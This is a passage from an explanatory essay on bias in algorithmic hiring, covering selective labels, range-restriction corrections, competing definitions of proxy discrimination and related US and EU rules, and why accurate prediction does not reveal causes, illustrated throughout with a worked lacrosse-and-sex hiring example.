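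A tiny chance of being hired is almost as much of a problem as no chance, because the estimates become unstable. If the managers had hired 2% of unskilled women, about five women would have to represent 250, each with a weight of 50. One hire more or less would change the estimated number of unskilled women by 50. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) warn of this instability when the probability of a positive decision is small.

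De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human decisions to fill in the missing outcomes. When people almost always reject a certain kind of case, their method records the rejection as the true outcome, then reweights the rest. They tested it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It made little difference on the real records, where few cases were near-certain rejections, but it helped a great deal on partly artificial data in which the researchers had made such rejections correct by design.

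This assumption is risky in hiring. In the running example, the method would correctly label unskilled women as poor performers. But if the managers' penalty for women were 0.6 instead of 0.2, they would never hire a woman, and the method would label skilled women as poor performers too. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared biases to later work. An employer can get real labels for such applicants only by giving some of them a chance, as Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021) propose in *Hiring as Exploration*.

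### Range restriction

Psychologists who study hiring tests have worked on a version of this problem, which they call range restriction, for more than a century. They usually measure a test's validity by the correlation between its scores and job performance, which would be 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. If a firm has already selected people for some trait, its employees will differ less in that trait than its applicants did, and the trait will look less relevant to the job than it is.

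Suppose performance rises steadily with test scores, with some scatter from other causes. Hiring only high scorers leaves the slope and the scatter unchanged. But the hires' scores are closer together, so differences in scores explain less of the variation in their performance, and the correlation falls. If the firm selected people on the test alone, the correlation among all applicants is

R = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

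where r is the correlation among the hires and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among hires. A firm that hires the top-scoring half of its applicants reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 of its original value, so U is 1.67. A correlation of 0.30 among its hires then implies 0.50 / 1.08, or 0.46, among applicants.

The formula can't correct every distortion caused by selection. In the running example, lacrosse and skill have a correlation of −0.10 among the hires, and the formula changes this to −0.09, although the true value is zero. The managers selected people on sex and skill, not on lacrosse, so the formula's main assumption is false.

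The size of the correction greatly affects how useful hiring tests appear. An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51, but the average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28. Adjusting for supervisors' inconsistent ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that such corrections had been far too large. In most validation studies, researchers give the test to current employees, whom the firm chose by some other method, so any restriction in the range of test scores is indirect and usually small. If the firm hired the top 30% of applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores falls only to about 90% of its value among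 all applicants.

Past reviewers often calculated U from the few studies that had data on applicants, then applied it to all the others. One European review had U for only a minority of its studies, where it averaged 1.61, and used those values to correct the whole set, although 78% of the studies were of current employees. Other reviewers inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that the test alone decided who was hired. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against SAT scores at 174 US colleges. The average offer rate of 62% implied a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

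They recommended against correcting studies of current employees without trustworthy information about the applicants. This change, along with their use of more studies, lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. Most selection methods that had ranked high still did, though their estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews moved to the top.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that missing applicant data do not justify assuming there was no restriction. It cites research in which the standard deviation of cognitive test scores among employees averaged around 0.7 times that among applicants, well below the 0.9 that Sackett and colleagues consider typical. It also cites older reviews that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of current employees, which would be surprising if restriction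 were much stronger in one type of study. Where applicant data are missing, the paper proposes estimating the spread of applicants' scores from national norms and adjusting it downwards, since applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce.

In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, a reply to a similar critique, Sackett and colleagues said they endorse correction when the necessary information exists. They were concerned about reviews of many studies, which often don't report how the employees were selected. They maintained that leaving out the correction usually makes estimates of validity only modestly too low.

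The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large U was in old studies that didn't record it. If the ratio was 0.9, the formula above raises a correlation of 0.31 to 0.34. If it was 0.7, the result is 0.42, and formulas designed for indirect restriction can give a higher value. An employer that uses a predictor today can avoid some of this guesswork by keeping the scores of all applicants, including those it rejects. It would then know the spread of scores among applicants, but to choose the right correction it would also have to know how its managers used those scores.

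## When a feature counts as a proxy

An employer that knows its records favour men can delete sex from them before fitting a predictor. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as ineffective, because other features still reveal the deleted characteristic. A single feature may reveal it, such as a name on a résumé, or a combination may, such as a person's browsing history. In the running example, lacrosse partly reveals an applicant's sex, and a short calculation shows exactly how much.

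### Where the deleted weight goes

Suppose the vendor starts with both lacrosse and sex as features and "hired" as the label. Least squares then splits each past decision into a score and an error:

hired = a + b × lacrosse + c × woman + e

Here "lacrosse" and "woman" are each 1 or 0, and e is the gap between the score and that applicant's outcome. The managers hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women, whether or not they played lacrosse. So a is 0.4, b is 0 and c is −0.2.

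Lacrosse also carries information about sex. Women make up 60% of the applicants who don't play and 20% of those who do, which gives a second equation,

woman = d + g × lacrosse + u

with d = 0.6, g = −0.4 and an error u. Putting the second equation into the first removes sex from it:

hired = (a + c × d) + (b + c × g) × lacrosse + (c × u + e)

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features it used. Neither u nor e is correlated with lacrosse, so the last bracket isn't either, and this equation must be the one that least squares finds when lacrosse is the only feature. The weight on lacrosse is now

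b + c × g = 0 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = +0.08

and the constant is 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. This is the score from the first section, with 36% for players and 28% for everyone else. Statisticians call the term c × g omitted-variable bias. It is the deleted weight multiplied by the difference in the share of women between players and others, and here it accounts for the whole gap. Among men, the managers hired 80 of the 200 players and 120 of the 300 others, which is 40% each time. Among women they hired 10 of 50 and 90 of 450, or 20%.

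The formula also explains the penalty on lacrosse that appeared when the vendor used only the performance of people who were hired. In those records, women are 25 percentage points more likely than men to be skilled, and they make up 11% of lacrosse players but 43% of non-players, a difference of −0.32. Multiplying 0.25 by −0.32 gives −0.08. Lacrosse is still a proxy for gender, but the sign changes because the label is different.

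Recording skill would not remove the bonus from a predictor trained on "hired". Skill is equally common among players and other applicants, so adding it as a feature leaves the weight on lacrosse where it was:

score = 0.08 + 0.4 (if skilled) + 0.08 (if the applicant plays lacrosse)

Deleting sex as a feature has cut the gap in average scores from 20 points to 2.4, with men now scoring 0.312 and women 0.288. But an employer that sets the cut-off at 0.5 will recommend men at four times the rate of women. Only skilled lacrosse players, who score 0.56, pass that cut-off, and they include 100 men and 25 women. The other 375 skilled applicants score 0.48, so the employer won't recommend them.

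The average gap is small only because lacrosse predicts sex poorly. If the features are combined in a weighted sum and are connected with hiring only through sex, the share of the 20 points they restore equals the share of the variation in sex they jointly explain. Lacrosse explains 12% of that variation. The table shows the effect of the vendor adding more features that each predict sex as well as lacrosse does and are unrelated to one another within each sex.

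| Features available | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|
| Lacrosse | 2.4 points |
| 5 such features | 8.1 points |
| 10 such features | 11.5 points |
| 20 such features | 14.6 points |
| 100 such features | 18.6 points |
| Sex itself | 20 points |

A résumé model like Amazon's, with some 50,000 terms to choose from, can combine enough of them to approach the bottom row. Barocas and Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other data also contain membership of a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes their warning that criteria which are "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership. An employer that removes everything related to sex, by whatever method, may therefore lose information about the job as well.

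Banning particular features has a similar weakness. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, notes that if the law forbade the use of postcodes and women's colleges, a machine learning system would use features that correlate with race and sex slightly less well, and then others if the law banned those too. She calls this the practical proxy problem. The "hard proxy problem", a name she takes from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, is that people need to know what makes a feature a proxy before they can ban proxies.

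### Correlation with the characteristic

Many people call any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic a proxy. Tschantz's survey of definitions, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), cites the writer Cathy O'Neil, who said that a zip code "of course is a proxy for race in our segregated society". O'Neil then asked how anyone could choose features, since there are so many proxies for race. Tschantz agrees that almost any two interesting variables will correlate at least weakly, so this definition covers nearly everything a predictor could use.

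A strong correlation with a trait such as race or sex isn't enough to make a feature a proxy for it. One of Tschantz's counterexamples is a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which correlates with race. If a predictor uses the test to forecast sickle-cell anaemia, it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation. Another is a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The room a visitor uses reveals their sex almost perfectly, but a program might use it only to predict which exit they will leave by.

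The size of a correlation also depends on which population is measured. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with a feature that is correlated with race in the United States as a whole, uncorrelated in Georgia, and strongly correlated in Atlanta, where most of the tool's users are. The correlation can also depend on which other features are known. The language someone speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are an immigrant once the country they live in is known.

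The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose that 25 of the 500 women in the running example went to a women's college. Attendance has a correlation of only 0.16 with sex, because most of the women didn't go to one, whereas playing lacrosse has a correlation of 0.35 in absolute value. An auditor who ranked features by correlation would worry about lacrosse first, even though everyone who went to a women's college is a woman, while the lacrosse players are four-fifths men and one-fifth women.

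In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value instead. Sharma measures how much that value multiplies the odds that an applicant belongs to the group. Knowing that an applicant plays lacrosse raises the odds that the applicant is a man from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. For the college, the factor is infinite.

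Sharma would apply the same minimum factor to every group, because a fixed probability threshold treats small groups differently. For a feature to make it 95% likely that a person belongs to a group, it must multiply the odds of membership by 19 if the group is half of the population, but by about 614 if it is 3%. The organization still has to choose the factor. Sharma suggests using accepted features as a guide, such as credit scores, which lenders may use even though they differ clearly between demographic groups. This relies on an earlier judgement about what is acceptable, so the measure can't replace that judgement.

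Researchers have also proposed a stricter definition, in which the proxy and the characteristic must each predict the other. Tschantz points out that a locker number would then not be a proxy for sex, because you could infer a visitor's sex from the number but not the number from the visitor's sex. Attending a women's college would not count either, because knowing that an applicant is a woman is not enough to infer that she attended one.

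All of these measures concern what a feature could reveal, which Tschantz calls its capacity. They don't measure whether a predictor uses the feature. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face photographs. A modern algorithm could probably infer skin colour from them, but a system built on the photographs doesn't necessarily use skin colour to disadvantage anyone. In the running example, lacrosse has some capacity and the predictor uses the feature, since changing that one entry moves an applicant's score by 8 points.

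### Predictive power that comes from the characteristic

The sickle-cell test seems innocent because it would predict the disease equally well among people of one race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) build on this idea in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, which US lawyers call disparate impact, and whose usefulness to the firm derives "at least in part" from that unequal effect. The firm may want to harm the group, but proxy discrimination can also occur unintentionally when the protected characteristic predicts something the firm cares about and no other available data capture that information more directly.

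Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer that, based on its model, charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is probably a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims if the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because adding race would not make membership any less predictive. Prince and Schwarcz assume that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

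The question in the insurance case also arises in hiring, because the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids both employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. For example, an employer's predictor could give lower scores to members of a support group for a genetic disease.

Applying the definition means comparing a feature's weight with and without the protected characteristic, as the formula above does. For lacrosse, b is zero, so the whole weight of 0.08 disappears once sex is a feature. Weerts and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which a hiring algorithm uses the vocabulary of application letters to predict qualifications, and more educated people have larger vocabularies but are less often religious. Religious applicants get lower scores on average, but vocabulary would still predict qualifications among people of the same religion,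 so Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect discrimination without a proxy.

Postcodes in lending are harder to classify. Hellman describes a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict repayment, and so rejects Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. Postcodes are also related to wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the bank took race into account. Hellman concludes that the definition doesn't cover this case, but she reads it as requiring that the predictive power come only from the protected characteristic. With the words "at least in part", the definition could cover it. If adding race reduced the weight on a postcode from 10 points to 7, race would account for the other 3. The remaining question would be whether income or other permitted data could supply the postcode's information more directly.

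Lacrosse raises a different difficulty because it helps predict whom the old managers hired but not how well people perform. Whether it meets the definition therefore depends on whether "usefulness" refers to the label or to the target. A similar definition from the US Federal Reserve requires that a feature's predictive power arise only through its association with the group. Sharma objects that, under this definition, whether a feature counts as a proxy changes with the outcome the model predicts. For a hiring tool this dependence seems right, since the same weight may reflect prejudice under one label and nothing under another. But it means that no one can draw up a permanent list of proxies.

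Comparing weights can also mislead when two features carry the same information. Tschantz gives the example of two identical features that each predict the label perfectly. Ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when both are available and a weight of 1 when it is the only one. Whichever feature an auditor started with would therefore appear to be a proxy for the other. Deciding which one is the proxy takes outside knowledge of how the features are related.

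### A history of discrimination

Some philosophers and lawyers think the bank's use of postcodes is troubling because of how the pattern arose. In earlier work, Hellman considered and then criticized the view that a feature is a proxy when it correlates with a protected characteristic because of past discrimination or injustice. Postcodes are a natural example because US lenders once refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining.

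Johnson defends a related view in *The Hard Proxy Problem*. As Hellman quotes her, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. The feature need not correlate with the group today, and Johnson considers the focus on correlation a "red herring".

These two versions apply differently to lacrosse. The predictor favours players because past managers favoured men, so its choices stem from discrimination and meet Johnson's condition. On the version Hellman considered, whether lacrosse counts as a proxy depends on why fewer women than men play it, which is a fact about sport and schools rather than the firm. Johnson's version suits hiring records better because it traces the predictor's choices back to the decisions that produced the label.

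Hellman's counterexample is a support group for people with a genetic disease and their families. They would probably seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them, yet screening people out because they belong to the group still looks like screening them out because of their genes.

Hellman also questions how Johnson chooses between theories. Johnson assumes that if a case feels morally dubious, the feature must be significantly connected to the protected group. Hellman replies that such intuitions may be about how people ought to treat the feature. If so, they can't be used to decide what a proxy is in a purely descriptive sense.

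### The decision-maker's intention

US constitutional law has a narrower test. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. In Hellman's terms, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if someone chose it for its correlation with sex.

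Employers can choose features as proxies. Tschantz mentions willingness to gather shopping carts, which he says Walmart used as a sign that a worker would not have high healthcare costs. The willingness and the low costs both come from good health, and neither causes the other.

Under this test, almost no feature that an algorithm selects by itself is a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI can't intentionally discriminate on its own, and the vendor in the running example asked only for the smallest squared error. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls the constitutional doctrine "essentially useless" for algorithms. He cites Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday, which Mobley filed after employers using its screening platform rejected him more than a hundred times. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination,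 but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

There is an argument for treating unintended proxies more leniently. According to Tschantz, the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole believe that one reason to forbid even accurate discrimination is that the open use of race or sex reinforces negative attitudes. A proxy that nobody has noticed can't do this. Alexander and Cole expect people to discover such proxies eventually, but they don't rule out that using them could remain acceptable even then. This argument concerns a rule's effect on attitudes, so it offers little to a woman who loses a job because a model gave weight to lacrosse, whether or not anyone finds out why.

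### Hellman's answer

Hellman thinks that the statistical, historical and intentional accounts all describe ways people use the word "proxy", and she sees no basis for calling one of them the correct one. She asks instead when the law or morality should treat a decision based on a feature as if it were based on a protected characteristic. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that the decision-maker must justify using it to the same high standard as using the characteristic itself, not that using it is wrong.

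Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. If discrimination means acting for a particular reason, only features that someone chose for that reason can be proxies. If it means that a characteristic caused the worse treatment, algorithms can use proxies too. Hellman holds the second view. In her example, an employer consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously rates a Black candidate's qualifications lower because of it. On the causal view this is race discrimination, even though race was not the employer's own reason.

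Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects some characteristics and not others. Hellman believes that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so by the first letter of their surname. For her, then, a feature is a proxy if using it conveys much the same message as using the protected characteristic would.

She applies this to a tool that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college. Sex affects who attends, and attendance affects the score. Because people know Wellesley as a women's college, excluding its graduates also expresses much the same thing as excluding women, so she counts attendance as a proxy for sex. The bank's postcodes are a less clear case, but they are plausibly a proxy for race because people associate lending exclusions by area with race. A university that prefers applicants whose parents did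 not attend college is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the preference to admit more Black and Latino students.

Hellman illustrates her view of what makes discrimination wrong but does not defend it in this paper, and the view is hard to apply to large predictors. Unlike a college name, a sum of several hundred small weights has no public meaning, but it may reproduce nearly the whole penalty on women. If discrimination is wrong because of its message, a vendor could make its tool less objectionable by replacing one recognizable feature with many obscure ones.

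The table compares these accounts on four cases. The last row extends Hellman's reasoning to lacrosse and the support group, and the intention row assumes nobody picked the feature to exclude a group.

| What makes a feature a proxy | Lacrosse | Postcode in lending | Women's college | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the characteristic | Moderate | Strong in segregated areas | Weak overall, but certain for graduates | Strong for members |
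| Predictive power from the characteristic (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes, if the label is "hired" | Perhaps in part | Yes, unless the college matters for other reasons | Yes |
| Past discrimination (Johnson) | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the tool marks it down | No |
| Intention | No | No | No | No |
| Same message as using the characteristic (Hellman) | Probably not | Plausibly | Yes | Probably |

Tschantz concludes from his survey that proxy discrimination is a cluster of related concerns with no single clear definition. He thinks the term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when each is stronger. He doubts that researchers should try to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such, because they would have to adopt an artificially narrow meaning or forbid almost all classification. He also surveys definitions based on causal diagrams, but these don't settle which definition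 is right.

### Proxies in recent rules

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", as quoted by DCI Consulting (2026). The Act is the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. This definition is based on correlation, but it sets no numerical threshold for "closely".

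A feature can meet California's definition of a proxy and still be lawful if its use doesn't discriminate. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that employers may not use an automated system or selection criteria that discriminate on a protected basis, and the regulations list a proxy as one kind of selection criterion, alongside employment tests and qualification standards. The vagueness of "closely" in the definition is therefore less serious, since a feature that falls outside the definition may still be part of a discriminatory system.

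Illinois took a different approach in an amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The amended section, *775 ILCS 5/2-102*, forbids employers to use artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions if it "has the effect" of subjecting people to discrimination based on a protected class. It also forbids them to "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The rule about effects applies whether or not a feature counts as a proxy, so it could cover lacrosse if a predictor's use of it led to discrimination against women.

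The part about zip codes depends on what "as a proxy" means, which the provision doesn't explain. An employer might use zip codes to estimate commuting time and find that they also correlate with race. That employer is using a proxy on the correlational view but not on the intentional view. On Prince and Schwarcz's view, the answer depends on how much of the predictive power comes from race. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023) was narrower when it was introduced. It covered race, or zip codes "when used as a proxy for race", as grounds for rejecting an applicant, whereas the enacted law extends to every protected class and isn't limited to rejections.

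The US federal government has meanwhile favoured the intentional meaning of "proxy". Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria functioning as proxies are illegal if the people who design or apply them mean to favour or harm someone because of a protected characteristic. Its examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. An unintended proxy in a hiring model would not fit this description, but a deliberate effort to recruit from underrepresented areas might.

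Weerts and colleagues explain that under European Union law, a decision can be direct discrimination if it relies on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, whatever the decision-maker intended. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated pregnancy as linked to sex in this way. Employers can almost never justify direct discrimination, although they can defend indirect discrimination if they have a good justification. Weerts and colleagues warn that the Court has applied the idea of an inextricable link intuitively and sometimes inconsistently, so passing a statistical test would not prove that a model is lawful.

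Some scholars want the law to set a numerical limit instead. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, says the law has no clear test for proxies. Fagan proposes comparing the total "proxy power" of the available decision tools, so that the one with the least would pass. Lawmakers could add caps as they learned more. Swisher would ignore individual features and measure how much a tool's recommendations reveal about a person's group. His measure, mutual information, is 0 bits if the recommendations reveal nothing and 1 bit if they fully reveal which of two equally large groups the person belongs to.

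In Swisher's illustration, a tool recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between race and recommendation is 0.278 bits, well above the ceiling of 0.1 that he offers as an example. This approach does not require identifying which of hundreds of features is acting as a proxy, and it would detect a penalty spread across many small weights. But it does not account for why the groups' results differ, so it would also flag a tool that measured skill perfectly if skill differed enough between the groups.

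The choice of ceiling also matters a great deal. If the tool in the running example recommended exactly the 250 lacrosse players, it would recommend 40% of the men and 10% of the women. The mutual information would be only 0.09 bits, because most men would also be rejected, so a rejection would reveal little about a person's sex. The tool would pass under Swisher's example ceiling even though its selection rate for women is a quarter of the rate for men. That is far below the four-fifths ratio that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact.

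## Why accurate prediction does not reveal causes

An auditor can calculate how strongly playing lacrosse correlates with sex, or with being hired, without knowing why either correlation exists. In the running example, lacrosse players were hired more often because managers favoured men and more men than women play. A vendor with real records would have to infer this, and a table that shows only who played and whom the managers hired fits other explanations equally well.

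### Two explanations of one table

Imagine another 1,000 applicants, whose managers pay no attention to sex. Here lacrosse teaches teamwork, so 40% of players have it, compared with 20% of other applicants. Managers hire 60% of the people who have teamwork and 20% of those who lack it. The share of players they hire is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

and the share of other applicants is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

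With the rates from the running example and 250 lacrosse players in each population, the two tables match in every cell, and least squares gives lacrosse the same weight of 0.08 with the same error. Testing the predictor on more applicants wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would be equally accurate in both populations. The explanations differ only in what would happen if people's habits changed.

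| | Managers favour men | Lacrosse teaches teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate among players | 36% | 36% |
| Hiring rate among others | 28% | 28% |
| Hiring rate if everyone played | 30% | 36% |
| Hiring rate if nobody played | 30% | 28% |

In either population, the predictor adds 8 points to the score of an applicant who takes up lacrosse and mentions it on the form. Whether playing would have changed a manager's mind depends on which explanation is true.

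Recording sex distinguishes these two populations. Where managers favour men, they hire 40% of the men whether or not they play, whereas in the teamwork population players are hired at a higher rate within each sex. But recording sex doesn't rule out every other explanation. In the running example, the managers rejected 180 of the 300 men who don't play. Suppose that 60 of these men would have got the job if they had played, and that playing makes no difference to anyone else. The records would be the same, since none of the 60 played, but making every man play would raise the men's hiring rate from 40% to 52%.

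Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) construct a similar case about a drug in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Half of the patients take the drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both for them and for those who don't, so the drug looks useless. But if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug, and none of them took it, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

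Such coincidences look contrived, and researchers often assume that they don't occur. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions, which they call arguably mild, often let researchers recover parts of a causal diagram from records alone. Even then, the direction of an arrow may remain unknown. Another of their examples can describe a firm where half of the staff have taken a training course. Perhaps the course motivates people and motivation earns good ratings, or good ratings motivate people and motivated people sign up for the course. If each link holds for 90% of the staff, 82% of those who took the course have good ratings under both explanations. If the firm sent everyone on the course, 82% would have good ratings under the first explanation, but only 50% under the second.

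### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions like these into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues put into formal terms.

| Level | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of lacrosse players did managers hire? | Records |
| Intervention | What share would they hire if everyone played? | An experiment |
| Counterfactual | Would they have hired this rejected applicant if she had played? | In general, not even an experiment |

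The notation distinguishes association from intervention. P(hired | lacrosse) is the hiring rate among people who happen to play. P(hired | do(lacrosse)) is the rate if someone made everybody play. To calculate it, Bareinboim and colleagues start with a structural causal model, a list of equations that set each variable according to its causes and background influences. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. In the running example, sex then no longer affects who plays lacrosse, so half of the players are women and the hiring rate is 30%.

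An association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

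Counterfactuals concern what would have happened to particular people. The old managers hire 60% of skilled men and 40% of skilled women. An experiment that varied only the sex stated on applications would reveal this gap, but not how many of the skilled women they rejected would have been hired as men. Of every 100 skilled women, the managers reject 60. If being a man never counts against anyone, 20 of those 60 would have been hired as men. If the 40 women they hired would all have been rejected as men, then all 60 would have been hired as men. Both possibilities produce the same hiring rates, so the probability that a rejected skilled woman lost the job because of her sex could be anywhere from one third to 1.

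The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. Here, "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention, there are no exceptions. For any causal model, one can construct another that produces the same records but gives a different result for some intervention, so more records or computing power can't show which model is right. When variables are correlated, one way to construct the second model is to let a single hidden cause determine all of them, so that none affects any other.

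Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem, but some of it has to come from outside the records. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the adage "no causes-in, no causes-out" for this requirement. For instance, a firm that knows its managers never saw applicants' hobbies can rule out that they rewarded lacrosse for its own sake.

### Shortcuts and equally accurate predictors

A predictor can do well in tests by relying on something its designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning and argues that many problems of neural networks are symptoms of it. The paper suggests that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including animals and students.

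*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a well-known early case in which a program that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was useful in the old photographs because the doctors may have known things that the pictures didn't show, but it would be missing when the program had to make the diagnosis itself. In the running example, lacrosse is useful in the same way when the label is "hired" and the vendor has deleted sex from the records, because a predictor can't fit those records as well without lacrosse.

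D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, in which many different predictors perform equally well on test records and the fitting procedure has no basis for preferring one. Suppose that every past applicant with a welding certificate went to the same college, and that no one else did. Then

score = 0.2 + 0.4 (if the applicant has the certificate)

and

score = 0.2 + 0.4 (if the applicant went to the college)

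give every past applicant the same score. So does any formula that splits the 0.4 between the two features. The difference appears only when someone applies with a certificate from elsewhere and gets 0.6 from one formula and 0.2 from the other. Unlike the bonus for lacrosse, a reliance on the college would not be the price of accuracy, because a formula that used only the certificate would fit just as well.

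D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to train 100 predictors for each of two language tasks. The predictors for each task had the same design and data and differed only in the random numbers used during training. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, the researchers compared each predictor's scores for sentences about a man and about a woman. They then measured how strongly the difference correlated with the real share of women in the occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors. On the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

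Accuracy was only weakly related to this reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. An engineer who kept the most accurate version would have learned little about how much it stereotyped. A model could also predict accurately without relying on strong stereotypes. BERT is long out of date, but underspecification can arise wherever two ways of reaching the same answers fit the training records equally well.

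The existence of equally accurate predictors limits what an explanation of any one of them can prove. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that these models often differ in how much each feature contributes. If an employer finds that "years of experience" has the largest weight in one predictor, that is poor evidence that the job needs experience, because another predictor with the same accuracy might give it little weight. Applicants also have a grievance when one model refuses them and an equally accurate one would accept them, which *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes as a "crisis of justifiability".

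### When coping with change requires causal knowledge

Some decisions require the right causal explanation. For example, a bet that pays two dollars if managers hire an applicant and loses one dollar if they don't is worth taking only when the chance of a hire is above one third. A bettor might know nothing about the applicant except that schools have made lacrosse compulsory. The chance is 36% if lacrosse teaches teamwork, so the bettor should accept, but 30% if managers merely favour men, in which case the bettor should decline.

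The bets can also show the size of the effect. Suppose schools make a random share of pupils play lacrosse and leave the rest alone. If lacrosse teaches teamwork, a good bettor will start accepting bets once that share passes 56%, because the overall hiring rate then reaches one third. An observer who knew the payoffs and the usual hiring rate of 30% could use this switching point to calculate the 36% hiring rate among pupils made to play.

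Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a decision after seeing some facts about its surroundings. Someone then changes the surroundings, for example by fixing or shifting the value of a variable, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent chooses perfectly after every change, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects its success. If the agent has a little regret, meaning that its average result falls slightly short of the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has the information it needs to choose well after each change.

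The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of the kind it covers, in which the decision doesn't change the agent's surroundings. Its requirement is demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable. The theorem shows that such an agent's choices contain as much information as a causal model, however the agent works internally.

A predictor fitted to one employer's past doesn't have to meet this demand. The fitting procedure compares scores with labels that all arose in the same way, and the lacrosse score has the smallest possible error whichever explanation is true. Richens and Everitt similarly note that in ordinary prediction, data from only one setting can't show whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features without additional assumptions. A vendor whose single predictor had to work at many firms with different managers would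 come closer to the theorem's conditions. But Richens and Everitt note that some changes, including new selection biases, don't fit naturally into their framework. An employer who trains a predictor on hires and then uses it on all applicants makes this kind of change.

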